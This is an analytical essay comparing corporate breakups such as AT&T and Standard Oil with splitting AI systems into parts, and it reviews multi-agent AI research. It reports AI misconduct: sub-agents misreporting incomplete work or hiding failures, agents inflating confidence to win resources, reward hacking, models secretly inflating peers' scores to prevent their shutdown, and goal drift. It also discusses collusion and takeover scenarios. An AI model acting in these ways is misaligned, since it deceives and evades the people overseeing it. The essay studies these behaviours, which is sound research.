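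A part of an AI system could acquire an aim of its own in four ways. Its instructions might cover one piece of the work and leave out the overall aim. The part might build up memories that the rest of the system lacks, or it might receive separate further training. Or the system might keep and copy whichever parts are best at winning resources. The centre could reverse some of these changes much more easily than others.

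### Instructions that leave out the overall aim

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams whose members had different roles and a common goal. They used five models, three from Anthropic and two from OpenAI, and 12 tasks in which business goals conflicted with ethical limits. Ten tasks called for a consulting proposal. One client, for example, was a regional bank that wanted higher profits, a goal the lender Countrywide Financial had once pursued through discriminatory lending. The other two tasks called for software, one program to recommend news to readers who clicked most on false stories and another to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis on a limited budget.

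A grading model scored each proposal for business value and for how well it followed Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models. With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams scored higher than single agents on business goals but lower on ethics, by 2.92 points on a seven-point scale in the consulting tasks. Single agents refused more often, and refusals received a perfect ethics score, but the gap was still 2.27 points when refusals were excluded. Human raters who did not know which system had written each proposal also judged the teams' proposals less ethical.

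Shen and colleagues attribute the gap to compartmentalised work. A manager agent divided the job, and constraints it left out of a sub-task tended to disappear. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while agents that prepared financial projections or searched the web did not. Other agents often ignored those concerns and then stopped emailing the agents that had raised them. On the software tasks, reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the work.

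The gap depended on the model. With the newer Opus 4.5, it nearly closed on the consulting and sepsis tasks but stayed as large as before on the news task. The OpenAI models showed no consistent gap. More importantly for the question of splitting, the agents did not pursue rival aims. Shen and colleagues gave them a common goal and did not make them compete for resources. The agents overlooked part of that goal, much as a division might neglect the company's reputation if its targets didn't include it.

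*Aligning AI Teams*, a follow-up with five Claude models, tested ways to restore the missing part. It found no sign that more capable models close the gap between a team and a single model. On the sepsis task, a team running the most capable model, Mythos Preview, caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the same model working alone, but on the news task the team's safety score was only 3 points lower. Agents responsible for one module often never ran the finished program, or saw it miss sepsis cases and left the problem to someone else. Three behaviours (testing the program, noticing the harm and trying to fix it) accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task.

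Group chats and peer review did not reliably help. The best remedy was for the manager to write down the whole system's safety requirements and make one programmer responsible for them, with authority to change any file. The teams then did about as well as single agents, except for one model on the news task. A centre can therefore largely undo this kind of divergence, but it does so through its authority over the parts, which it would lose in a split.

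Changing a model's role can also affect whether it refuses harmful requests. In *Delegated Misalignment*, Ying, Yan and colleagues (2026) found that four of six models carried out such requests more often when one agent passed them to another than when a single agent received them, while the other two did so less often.

### Memories that differ

Two copies of a model may act differently because they have read different things. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave agents memories of preferences, such as impatience or a concern for cost, and then set them tasks to which those preferences did not apply (*Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*). The memories affected the actions of all eight models. The agents used worse tool settings 38% to 83% of the time, compared with 5% to 12% when the memories were neutral.

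An agent can also pick up a changed aim from another agent's history. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) had models manage a simulated fund for profit while messages urged them to cut emissions instead. All the models except the older GPT-4o-mini kept to the goal for 30 steps. But when they took over from a GPT-4o-mini agent that had already drifted, several also departed from the goal.

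New instructions do not always correct this. Menon and colleagues changed some agents' goal halfway through a run and left their earlier messages in place. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal, but the version of Sonnet that reasons before it answers usually switched. The results varied so much between models that they are a poor guide to how newer ones will behave.

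The centre can reliably fix this by starting a fresh copy without the old history, but it then loses whatever useful knowledge the part had gained. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how an agent that repeatedly summarises its own notes can turn a user's mild preference into a strong one, and proposes measuring how far the memory has moved from a trusted record. A centre with such a record could instead correct the distorted notes and keep the rest.

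### Separate further training

Wei Dai assumed that copies of one AI can specialise and still keep the same aims. Training is the obvious way to make them specialise, but it can change more than their skills. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which models that learned to exploit flaws in the grading of coding tasks also began to misbehave more broadly. Standard safety training removed the broader misbehaviour in tests that resembled chat, but not in tests where the models acted as agents.

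Training can give part of an AI system an unintended aim if that aim earns the same reward as the intended one. Suppose the part that handles shipping is rewarded for each delivery it records, and every delivery it records during training really arrives. Training would then reward a part that aims to record deliveries just as much as one that aims to deliver goods. The two would behave differently only later, when a delivery is hard to make but still easy to record. Smyth and colleagues offer this as one possible reason why agents claim to have finished work they have not done.

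The centre could restore a copy saved before the training, but that copy would lack the new skills. Retraining might preserve the skills but leave some of the problem. After its o3 model made false claims about its own actions, OpenAI began to reward models for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still reported 48.4% of their incomplete reviews as complete. Neither case involved training the parts of one system separately and then comparing their aims, so we do not know how often specialisation would make those aims diverge.

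### Selection among parts that compete

A population of parts can change its aims without any part changing. Suppose a centre makes more copies of the sub-agents that report the best results. If some sub-agents exaggerate, they will become more common even if none of them is trying to spread.

Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, analyses selection in firms that use AI agents with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology:

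average w × change in average π = Cov(w, π) between groups + average Cov(w, π) within groups.

Here π is the trait, w is the number of copies an agent leaves, and Cov (covariance) is positive when π and w tend to rise together.

Suppose two AI systems have ten sub-agents each. The first has eight honest sub-agents and two that exaggerate, and the second has two honest ones and eight that exaggerate. In the first system, each honest sub-agent leaves 1.5 copies on average and each exaggerator leaves 2. The second system does worse because it has so many exaggerators, so its honest sub-agents leave 0.5 copies each and its exaggerators leave 1. The honest share falls from 80% to 75% in the first system and from 20% to 11% in the second. But it rises from 50% to 52% across both, because the first system grows to 16 sub-agents while the second shrinks to 9. In the equation, the between-group term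 is 0.105 and the within-group term is −0.08.

In a consolidated system with no rivals, selection acts only within the group, so honesty would steadily decline. But the centre decides which parts to copy, and it can reverse the decline by using its own tests to choose them, provided that exaggerators can't cheat on those too. Harré's theory is about firms and does not measure how fast such selection would work inside an AI system.

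### Do sub-agents mislead the centre?

Agents often hide failures from whoever gave them the work. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, gave 11 models ordinary tasks that they could not complete as instructed, for example because the tool for opening a file was broken. The rate at which models did not report the problem ranged from 27.5% for GPT-4.1 to 97.5% for Kimi-K2. Nobody had given the models a reason to lie, and telling them to be honest reduced the deception only a little.

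Smyth and colleagues asked agents to review sets of files and then checked which files they had opened. Agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of runs, and in 80.4% of those runs they either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. In a separate experiment with six models, more reviews covered every file when agents were required to use sub-agents. But of the reviews that were still incomplete, 83% to 100% were misleading, depending on the model. The experiment did not establish whether the sub-agents had misled the coordinator or the coordinator had misled the user. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

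Some bad reports may be honest mistakes. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that passed 225 tests and reported that it was done, but had sent its work to the wrong branch of the project. The coordinator can also be at fault. In *Lost in Delegation* (2026), a sub-agent correctly dated a novel to 2016, but the coordinator rejected the answer because it remembered the date as 2022.

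To lobby as parts of a company do, a part of an AI system must also slant its reports to get resources. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of this. Agents reported their confidence in their work on a scale from 0 to 1, and a coordinator selected the work with the highest reported confidence. When the agents learned that they would benefit from being selected, they raised their reports by 0.218 on average, although their evidence had not changed.

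A penalty for inaccuracy reduced the exaggeration but did not end it. An agent that inflates its report by d loses about ηd², where η is the weight of the penalty, and gains the whole benefit b if it crosses the cutoff. Exaggerating enough to cross the cutoff therefore raises its payoff whenever b > ηd². If η is 1 and b is 0.1, an agent 0.2 short of the cutoff loses 0.04 and gains 0.1. Zhou and colleagues then tried a payment rule that also cancelled the benefit of selection, and let the agents look up the expected payoff of each report. Only 2.1% crossed the cutoff, compared with 75.3% under the accuracy penalty alone.

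*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Agents misstated their preferences under an allocation rule that rewarded doing so, and mostly told the truth under rules that did not. In *Trilemma* (2026), one assistant was told that its user wanted to avoid working with a certain colleague. It accepted another appointment, then gave that appointment as the reason for turning down the shared task. An assistant without that instruction moved the appointment and took the task.

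In all three experiments, the researchers gave the agents a private interest, so the results don't show that parts of an AI system acquire such interests on their own. They do show that language models will lobby if they have something to gain, and that a centre can often remove the gain by changing the rules.

### Loyalty to other models

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* provides better evidence of an unassigned aim. It found that every model tested would sometimes act against its instructions to protect another model. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), some models raised the scores of poorly performing peers to save them from being shut down. The prompt had not asked them to do this. If the parts of a system graded each other, such behaviour would keep weak parts running with resources that strong ones could have used, as corporate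 socialism does with a company's divisions.

It is less clear that models favour their own copies. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reviews studies in which models judging several answers preferred their own. Some researchers think the models simply prefer familiar wording. Either way, a centre would be unwise to rely on copies of one model to assess each other.

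### Do AI coordinators divide budgets too evenly?

In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 20 large models assign tasks to 12 smaller ones of varying ability. They measured efficiency as successes relative to cost, and evenness on a scale where 1 means every small model gets the same number of tasks.

| Who assigned the tasks | Evenness | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
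| Random choice | 0.82 | 33.8 |
| The 20 large models | 0.42 to 0.64 | 34.9 to 69.5 |
| A rule favouring the most efficient recipients | 0.25 | 122.2 |

The large models clearly favoured stronger recipients, and Shi and colleagues criticise most of these models for accepting too much inequality. But judged by output alone, the models spread the work too widely, and even the best achieved only 57% of the simple rule's efficiency. This isn't necessarily corporate socialism, because the models received feedback on fairness as well as efficiency and may have been balancing the two. They also saw only the last three rounds, which made it harder to learn which recipients were stronger.

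*Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that models put efficiency before fairness unless told otherwise, but that their decisions became biased when they had a share in the proceeds. A centre that also does some of the work may therefore allocate less well than one that only coordinates.

### How diverging aims affect the case for a split

Keeping an AI system whole takes more resources when its parts' aims diverge. The centre has to check the parts' work, and it wastes computing power when their reports are misleading. A split would end the checking and the waste, but the centre could no longer correct a part.

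Let m be the cost of checking in each period and r the loss from misdirected computing power. Let L be the value, judged by the system's original aims, that would be lost if the part pursued its own aim unchecked, and let k be the share of that loss that the centre prevents. Setting aside the cost of separation, a split pays only if

m + r > kL.

Suppose m is 2, r is 4 and k is 0.8. A part that does its work properly but always asks for too much computing power might have an L of 3. Splitting it off saves 6 and gives up 2.4, for a gain of 3.6. A part that is working towards a different result might have an L of 20. Splitting it off saves 6 but gives up 16, for a loss of 10. Releasing a part therefore becomes more dangerous as its aims differ more from the system's.

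The danger can also grow with time. If drift reduces the value of a part's work by 1% a month, a centre that resets the part every month never loses more than about 1% of that value. If the part is independent and nobody else corrects it, its work will be worth 21% less after two years.

Even for the part that only wants more computing power, the centre can do better than a split by fixing the part's budget in advance, so that exaggeration gains nothing. *Agent Contracts* (2026) describes how a coordinator can set enforceable limits for its sub-agents that together stay within the total budget. A fixed budget saves the 4 lost to misdirected computing power and keeps the centre's power to correct the part, so it beats the split's 3.6 even before the cost of separation is subtracted. The centre can no longer move computing power where it is most useful, but a split would have the same drawback.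 A split is better only if the centre can't keep to the fixed budget, or if k is so low that its power to correct the part is worth very little.

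## When do outsiders trust a split, and does it last?

A company whose divisions work together perfectly can still lose business because it owns them all. Customers and creditors judge each division partly by what the others do, and better management at headquarters may not reassure them. In 1995 this problem helped persuade AT&T to give up one of its largest businesses.

### Why AT&T's customers avoided its equipment

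The 1984 breakup took away AT&T's local telephone companies but left it with its long-distance service and equipment maker, Western Electric. By 1995 the equipment business had sales of about $20 billion a year. Many of its customers were other telephone companies, including AT&T's former local companies, and AT&T openly planned to compete with them for local calls. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A Message for U.S. Business* (1995), these customers felt that buying from AT&T meant helping a potential competitor. Customers abroad were uneasy for the same reason.

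On 20 September 1995, AT&T announced that it would split into three companies. ICMR's *Reorganizing AT&T* (2003) puts annual revenue at $49 billion for the communications company (which kept the AT&T name), $20 billion for the equipment maker (which became Lucent), and $8 billion for the computer maker NCR. An analyst quoted in Lightwave's *AT&T restructures into three independent entities* thought AT&T had recognised that it "could not continue to sell equipment to firms it was attacking".

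A telephone company had two reasons to hesitate before buying from AT&T. It might have to reveal its plans, which AT&T's telephone business could then use against it. Even if the telephone business never learned of those plans, the purchase would strengthen AT&T. In *Vertical Disintegration*, Chen (2005) models a supplier whose costs fall as it produces more. Buying from this supplier makes it a stronger rival, so a competitor may buy elsewhere unless the supplier's price is well below the alternatives.

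Suppose, with invented numbers, that AT&T's switch is worth 10 more to a telephone company than any other switch at the same price. The telephone company sees a 20% chance that AT&T will misuse the telephone company's plans, which would cost it 40, and it expects to lose another 5 because the sale strengthens a rival. Its expected loss is 0.2 × 40 + 5 = 13, more than the 10 it would gain, so it buys a worse switch. If AT&T could convince it that the chance of misuse was only 5%, the expected loss would fall to 7 and it would buy from AT&T. If the equipment maker were independent, nearly all the loss would disappear.

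A company can have this reason to split even when its divisions get along. AT&T's customers had more to fear if its divisions cooperated, because a loyal equipment division would pass anything useful to the telephone business.

AT&T's shares rose 10.6% on the day of the announcement, adding about $9 billion to its value, but customers' suspicion explains only part of the rise. AT&T was also giving up most of its loss-making computer manufacturing, and its chairman, Robert Allen, complained of the time and cost of integrating businesses whose strategies sometimes conflicted. According to *The rise and demise of Lucent Technologies* (Lazonick and March, 2010), Lucent's sales grew by more than 17% a year from 1995 to 1999, but this was during the internet boom. Revenue then fell from $38.3 billion in 1999 to $8.8 billion in 2006, when Lucent merged into its French rival Alcatel. None of these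 figures shows how many customers bought from Lucent because it had left AT&T.

### When a promise is enough

AT&T could have promised to keep its equipment customers' plans secret and to treat those customers as well as its own telephone business. But customers would rarely have found out if AT&T broke such a promise, and headquarters could have ordered the equipment division to break it at any time. Outsiders therefore believe such promises only if the parts are independent in the ways that matter to them. For secrecy, the parts must be unable to see each other's information. Fair treatment also requires that nobody who profits from favouritism can order it.

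Suppose a company is worth 100 under delegation, and independence would attract new customers worth 12. A split costs 4, and the separated parts lose another 5 because they coordinate less well, so the owners end up with 100 + 12 − 5 − 4 = 103. If the company instead paid an outside auditor 1 to check its internal barriers, and this convinced half of those customers, the owners would have 105 without splitting. If the auditor convinced only a quarter of them, the owners would have 102, and the split would be better.

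### Separations meant to contain liability

Some companies separate a business so that people with claims against it cannot reach the rest of the company's money. These companies want outsiders to accept that the parts are independent, but the outsiders have good reason to object.

In 2006 the oil company Kerr-McGee completed the spin-off of its chemicals business, Tronox, and left it with decades of environmental liabilities. Tronox went bankrupt in 2009. In 2013 a federal bankruptcy court in New York ruled that Kerr-McGee had fraudulently put its oil and gas assets beyond the reach of creditors. Anadarko, which had since bought Kerr-McGee, settled the case for $5.15 billion. Tronox had its own board and shareholders, but the court also looked at what resources it had received to pay its debts.

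In 2021, Johnson & Johnson created a subsidiary, LTL Management, to hold the claims of people who said the company's talcum powder had given them cancer, and LTL filed for bankruptcy. In January 2023, a federal appeals court ordered the case dismissed because Johnson & Johnson had agreed to fund LTL, so it was not in financial distress. But later that year, another appeals court upheld an order that shielded Georgia-Pacific from asbestos lawsuits while a subsidiary created to hold those claims was in bankruptcy.

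Even when such a separation succeeds, the owners may gain only what the claimants lose, and such a gain does not count towards F in the test for a split.

### Standard Oil and its common owners

The shareholders who own both companies just after a spin-off may not want them to compete. Suppose one company could gain 10 by cutting prices in the other's territory, which would cost the other 15. Shareholders with equal stakes in both would lose from this. If the first company's managers give the other's profits a weight of k, they will cut prices only if

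10 > 15k,

that is, if k is below two thirds. The weight should fall as the two groups of shareholders become more different.

The best-known example is Standard Oil, which the Supreme Court ordered to dissolve in 1911. Its shareholders received stock in each successor company. There were 38 successors according to Crandall's *The Failure of Structural Remedies in Sherman Act Monopolization Cases* (2001), and 34 by other counts. John D. Rockefeller kept about a quarter of each company, according to SlashGear's *What Happened To Standard Oil, The Once-Largest Oil Company In The World*.

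Six years later, the successors were still not competing much. The Federal Trade Commission (1917) investigated why the price of gasoline rose 75% to 85% in the second half of 1915, faster than costs. It found that the Standard companies had divided the country into 11 sales territories and did not seriously compete across the boundaries. Most of their shareholders were the same people, and several senior officers of one company held large stakes in others. The commission concluded that the lack of competition had contributed to the price rise. Time reported that a Senate committee led by Robert La Follette also accused the companies of dividing up the market.

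Common ownership may not be the only explanation. Crandall points out that the successor refiners were far apart and had kept whatever assets they held before the breakup, so some had many pipelines and others had none. Even companies with no owners in common would have needed time to build refineries and depots in each other's territory. The commission didn't separate the effect of ownership from that of distance.

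Crandall also tested whether the price and production of crude oil changed after 1911, using the years 1889 to 1917 and allowing for economic growth, electricity production and the opening of the western oil fields. He found no significant change in price, and production was, if anything, slightly lower than expected. Standard's share of American refining had already fallen from 82% in 1899 to 64% in 1911, and it fell only slightly faster afterwards. New competitors in Texas, Oklahoma and California had been taking Standard's business before the court acted.

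These results are weak evidence about what full independence would have done. The data end only six years after the breakup, when the successors still had mostly the same owners. They also cover crude oil rather than gasoline, for which Crandall had no suitable annual prices. Crandall had consulted for Microsoft, which was fighting a breakup order when he wrote the paper, but his data and method are open to inspection.

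Shareholders seem not to have expected much change either. *Titan Agonistes* (2004) finds no statistically significant abnormal return for Standard's shareholders at the main events of the case, and reports that Rockefeller's fortune tripled after the court's order. Shareholders may have thought that the breakup would leave Standard's power intact, or that Standard had little power left to lose in the growing parts of the market.

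### What changed after the Bell breakup

Before 1984, AT&T controlled a group of companies it called the Bell System, which provided more than 85% of local telephone service and had similar shares of long-distance service and telephone equipment. Competitors in long-distance service and equipment needed Bell's local network to reach customers. According to the *Supplemented Statement of Mark Rosenblum*, the Justice Department accused Bell of withholding technical information from rival manufacturers and of subsidising its own equipment with monopoly revenue.

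An integrated company may gain by making its network work badly for rivals. Sappington modelled this sabotage and found that when rivals have very similar costs, separation can lower prices for consumers even if the integrated company saves a lot by running both businesses. The result depends on the kind of competition, so the model does not support separation in every case.

After the breakup, the local Bell companies bought more of their equipment elsewhere. The share they bought from Western Electric, their former sister business, fell from 92% in 1982 to 58% in 1986, according to figures cited in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022). The number of companies making telephone equipment rose from 259 in 1982 to 403 in 1987. The change in buying is better evidence of independence than a new company name or board, because it shows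 that the local companies no longer favoured Western Electric.

Watzinger and Schnitzer used patents to measure the effect on innovation. They identified 232 fields of technology in which Bell had received at least five patents between 1965 and 1974, and compared them with closely related fields in which it had not. Their estimate is

effect = growth in Bell's fields − growth in related fields.

Patenting in Bell's fields and in the other fields followed similar paths until 1982, when AT&T agreed to the breakup. Over the rest of the decade, patents in Bell's fields rose by 19.0% relative to the others (95% confidence interval 7.0% to 31.1%), or about 1,065 extra patents a year. The patents also covered a wider variety of technologies, and other telecommunications companies spent more on research.

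All of the gain came from other companies, mostly ones that already held patents. To estimate what Bell would have done without the breakup, the researchers combined the patent records of IBM, Kodak and General Electric to match Bell's record up to 1981. Bell's successors filed about 24% fewer patents than this benchmark, but more of the kind that later inventors cited heavily. The breakup was therefore good for innovation as a whole, but a company deciding whether to split would not count its rivals' patents as a gain.

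The results may partly reflect other changes in the early 1980s, such as the arrival of software patents and new rules for data services. When Watzinger and Schnitzer excluded software and data patents, the increase was still 16.1%.

Crandall considers the Bell breakup the one major case that increased competition, but he thinks a rule giving every long-distance company equal access to the local networks would have worked as well. Watzinger and Schnitzer reply that regulators had spent more than 60 years trying to change Bell's behaviour without breaking it up. Their study cannot settle whether equal access alone would have worked as well, because the court decree that broke up Bell also imposed equal access and banned the local companies from making equipment.

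They found a similar increase after the breakup of Standard Oil, when patents in oil-related technologies rose by 14.9% relative to those in other technologies (confidence interval 5.3% to 24.6%). This estimate is less reliable. Because early patent records were incomplete, they counted a technology as related to oil if a patent from the 1930s mentioned oil in its title or its owner's name. This made technologies that oil companies entered after 1911 more likely to be counted. The spread of the car also increased demand for new refining methods at about the same time.

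### When mergers increased innovation

In *Factories of Ideas?*, Creanza (2025) reaches almost the opposite conclusion by studying the wave of American mergers between 1895 and 1904, when more than 2,600 firms combined. Many merged to stop competing on price, as the courts had banned cartels but not mergers. Technology had little to do with these decisions, so the firms that merged were probably not just the ones that would have invented more anyway.

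For firms that already held patents, Creanza added up the patents of all the companies in each merger and compared the change in that total after the merger with the change at firms that had not merged. The merged firms gained about 6 patents a year, roughly a fourfold increase. They also gained about 0.6 breakthroughs a year, meaning patents that were both new and influential, which was roughly a sixfold increase.

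Much of the gain seems to have come from research laboratories. Merging made a firm that already held patents 16 percentage points more likely to open a laboratory, and about half of the extra breakthroughs came from inventors who lived within 50 kilometres of one. To check that laboratories did not simply attract better inventors, Creanza followed inventors who moved between firms and found that they became more productive when they joined a firm with a laboratory.

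He estimates that the mergers increased breakthroughs across the whole economy by 13% between 1905 and 1940. The increase was about 30% in fields close to science, such as chemistry and electronics, but breakthroughs fell by nearly 7% in other fields. In established scientific fields, breakthroughs still increased when he left out the merged firms, so those firms did not simply take inventions away from others.

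The Bell and merger studies conflict less than they first appear to. A laboratory is a large fixed expense that a small firm may be unable to afford, so a merger can make new research possible. The 1984 breakup left most of Bell Laboratories with AT&T rather than dividing research among dozens of small firms, and it freed other companies from Bell's control of the local network. Creanza's estimates also combine the effects of size and market power, so they don't show that a firm needs to dominate its market to do more research.

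Training a model is a similarly large fixed expense for an AI system. Two fragments that each trained their own model would together pay for training twice or have to accept smaller models. They could avoid this by sharing one model, but outsiders would then have more reason to doubt that the fragments were independent.

### How separated companies recombined

The Bell decree needed constant supervision. The successor companies asked the court for exceptions 35 to 40 times a year in the decree's first eight years, and by 1993 the average pending request was about four years old. Congress ended the decree in 1996.

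The regional companies then began to merge. SBC, one of the original seven, bought two of the others, Pacific Telesis and Ameritech, and finally bought AT&T itself in 2005 (WordDisk, *1982 U.S. government action to end AT&T Corp's monopoly over telephone services*). That purchase put local and long-distance service back under one owner 21 years after the breakup. As early as 1995, Lightwave's analyst had expected the regional companies to merge, because he thought they would need to be larger to resist the slimmer AT&T. A split can therefore lead other companies to combine.

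Standard Oil's successors took longer to recombine. Standard Oil of New Jersey, which became Exxon, and Standard Oil of New York, which became Mobil, merged in 1999. By then each had competed with other large oil companies for decades, so the merger did not restore the old monopoly.

Lucent never rejoined AT&T. It merged with another equipment maker, so its customers did not regain their old reason to distrust it. A merger undoes a split only if it reunites the businesses that outsiders wanted to keep apart.

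### What would an outsider check in an AI system?

Suppose a drug company wants the shipping part of an AI system to deliver medicines for its clinical trials. The delivery records would show which medicines the company is testing and where. If the system also has a drug-discovery part, the company is in much the same position as a telephone company buying from AT&T. Splitting the system might win the drug company's business, but the company would want evidence that the parts had really separated.

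The drug company would have to look beyond the legal ownership of the two parts, because they could still share several things:

| What the parts share | Why an outsider might worry | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) | The parts may favour each other or make the same choices | How each part treats the other compared with a stranger |
| Training | Records from one part may help to train the other | Which data enter training, and who receives the new model |
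| Hardware | Whoever runs the machines may be able to read both parts' data or cut off their computing power | Who administers the machines and holds the encryption keys |
| Operator | One company may be able to command both parts | Who can change permissions, budgets and instructions |

Two running copies of a model do not exchange information just because they share weights. If neither copy can reach the other's records, the drug company's secrets may be safe. But they could leak later if the operator trains a new version on the delivery records and gives it to both parts. Identical copies might also avoid competing without communicating, because each can guess what the other will do. A customer that only wants secrecy may accept this, but one that wants two competing suppliers should not.

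A shared operator is more like the common owners of Standard Oil. If it profits from the drug-discovery business and can read the shipping part's records, the customer can rely only on the operator's promise. The Federal Trade Commission faced a similar problem in 1917, and one of its proposals was to let common shareholders keep their stock but not their votes. An operator could likewise keep the income from the shipping part but give an outside trustee the sole power to direct that part. The operator would still want the drug-discovery part to do well, but it could no longer order the shipping part to help.

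The customer could also test for leaks by planting false records, such as deliveries for a trial that does not exist, and watching whether the drug-discovery part reacts. If each planted record had a 10% chance of producing a visible reaction, the customer would have about a 12% chance of seeing none after 20 records (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12) and about a 4% chance after 30. The test would still miss leaks that the drug-discovery part used discreetly, and that part could ignore any records it recognised as false.

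Behaviour over a longer period is harder to fake. An outsider could check how often the shipping part gives its former partner better prices or earlier deliveries than it gives similar customers. The fall in the Bell companies' purchases from Western Electric is a similar measure. Some continued dealings would be innocent, because a former partner may offer the best terms. The comparison therefore has to account for price and quality.

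### Keeping the parts separate

Companies usually need months or years to merge, and regulators and shareholders can often stop them. Two AI systems could recombine much faster if one operator controlled both. The operator might only have to give one centre the passwords to both systems and copy their memories into a shared store. The drug company would then have to worry about everything it had already disclosed.

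Suppose the drug company would lose 50 if its trial records were disclosed, and the records remain sensitive for five years. If the parts have a 10% chance of recombining each year, the chance that they do so within five years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. The expected loss is about 20, even if the shipping part keeps every secret while it is independent. If the arrangement is worth only 15 to the drug company, it will refuse.

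An operator could reduce this risk by deleting the records after each delivery, if it also keeps them out of training data and backups. It could let the customer hold the encryption key, so that reuniting the parts would not expose the records. Or it could deposit money with a third party, which would pay it to customers if the parts recombined early. If the deposit were 60 and the operator stood to gain 40 from recombining early, it would have no reason to do so. This works only if the third party can detect a secret reunion and the operator cannot recover the deposit by itself.

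A permanent barrier would be wasteful if the reason for the split disappeared. If the system stopped doing drug discovery, for instance, the drug company would no longer be helping a competitor, and both it and the operator might gain from reuniting the shipping part with the rest. The original agreement could allow this once the old records had lost their value or the customers whose secrets were at stake had consented. The operator alone should not decide that the reason has disappeared, because it would have the same incentive to say so whether or not it was true.

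## Would a divided AI system be less dangerous?

The drug company wants to know whether the shipping part will keep its secrets, while everyone else has the broader concern of whether the system will do harm. An AI system is misaligned if it works towards aims that its makers and users did not intend. The test for a split measures value by the aims the system had before it split, so it can't be used to judge whether people should welcome the splitting of a misaligned system. If those aims are harmful, a split that raises the value of the work from 112 to 115 makes matters worse.

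### What division could prevent

If the centre of a consolidated system is misaligned, a part that notices can do little, because the centre can ignore its warning or shut it down. An independent part could refuse to help and alert people. Division would also limit what each part could do alone. If one part controlled a laboratory and another controlled the lorries, a harmful plan that needed both resources could go ahead only if the two parts agreed.

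People could get some of this protection without a split by giving an outside monitor the power to stop the centre. In either case, adding checkers helps only if they make different mistakes. Three checkers that each miss half of all harmful plans will together miss an eighth if their mistakes are unrelated, but half if they all miss the same plans.

Division may also keep errors from spreading. If the shipping part's records become corrupted, a separate drug-discovery part can keep working. But errors can travel between systems even when neither owns or commands the other. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation by Gu and colleagues in which a single doctored image spread harmful instructions through a network of up to a million agents. The number of steps this took grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. For instance,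 if the number of affected agents doubled at each step, starting from one, it would pass a million after 20 steps. Whether division contains an error therefore depends on what the parts accept from each other as well as on who controls them.

*AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (Millidge, 2026) adds that when there are many systems, people can learn from one system's failures and correct the others, whereas a single dominant system has to be right the first time. Several systems might also join forces against one that was becoming too powerful. But competition could gradually erode the values people wanted the systems to have.

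### One system or ten

In a draft paper, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask whether people would be safer with one superintelligent system or many. They imagine that each new system has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. A single dominant system would have a 10% chance of being safe, while in a large population about a tenth of the systems would share those values. They tentatively prefer the large population, because a friendly minority might protect people, and people might gain influence by joining coalitions, as small states do. But if the systems fought a long war, humanity could become a "civilian casualty", and gambling on one system might then be safer.

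With ten systems, the odds depend on how many have to be safe and on whether their chances are independent:

| Systems that must be safe | If outcomes are independent | If all ten share one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 65% | 10% |
| At least two | 26% | 10% |
| At least three | 7% | 10% |
| All ten | 1 in 10 billion | 10% |

The 65% is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, the chance that at least one of the ten is safe. Ten independent systems are safer than one if one or two safe systems are enough to protect people, but more dangerous if it takes three or more. One safe system might be enough if it could detect and block whatever the others tried. But if any unsafe system could cause a catastrophe by itself, ten independent systems would be more dangerous than one, because all ten would have to be safe.

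The ten copies produced by a split are not independent, because they all start with the original's aims. The 10% in the last column is the chance that at least one copy is safe, before anyone knows how the original turned out. If the original turned out misaligned and the copies keep its aims, that chance is close to zero. Getting near 65% would require systems that acquired their aims separately.

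Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also model whether two systems would remain two. The first to become powerful prepares an attack, and the second prepares a defence. The attack succeeds if

attack time < lag + defence time,

where the lag is how much later the second system started. If an attack takes 6 days to prepare, a defence takes 4 and the lag is 3, the attack comes first and only one system survives. Two equal fragments would start together, so the lag would be zero and the defence would be ready in time. An even split may therefore be more stable than a rivalry between systems that different developers finish at different times. The model assumes that the first system attacks as soon as it can and that the two cannot bargain, so it does not cover fragments that would rather cooperate.

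### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues divide failures in groups of AI agents into three types. In miscoordination, agents fail to work together even though they share a goal. In conflict, agents with different goals end up with a result that could have been better for at least one of them and worse for none. Collusion is cooperation that people do not want, as when competitors work together to keep prices high.

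To demonstrate miscoordination, Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules and another on Indian ones. Both were supposed to make way for emergency vehicles, but one had learned to pull over to the right and the other to the left. They failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. On a real road, such a failure could harm a bystander, the patient in the ambulance. In a study of companies, Gertner and colleagues found that investment improved after a spin-off only in units unrelated to their parents. Perhaps related units lost useful coordination when they left, although the researchers did not test this.

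Agents often come into conflict over what they share. A 2024 experiment by Piatti and colleagues tested 15 language models in groups that managed fishing grounds, pastures and pollution. Even the best models prevented the resource's collapse only 54% of the time. The closest corporate parallel is the shared brand in the model by Rajan and colleagues, where no headquarters is left to protect the brand after a split.

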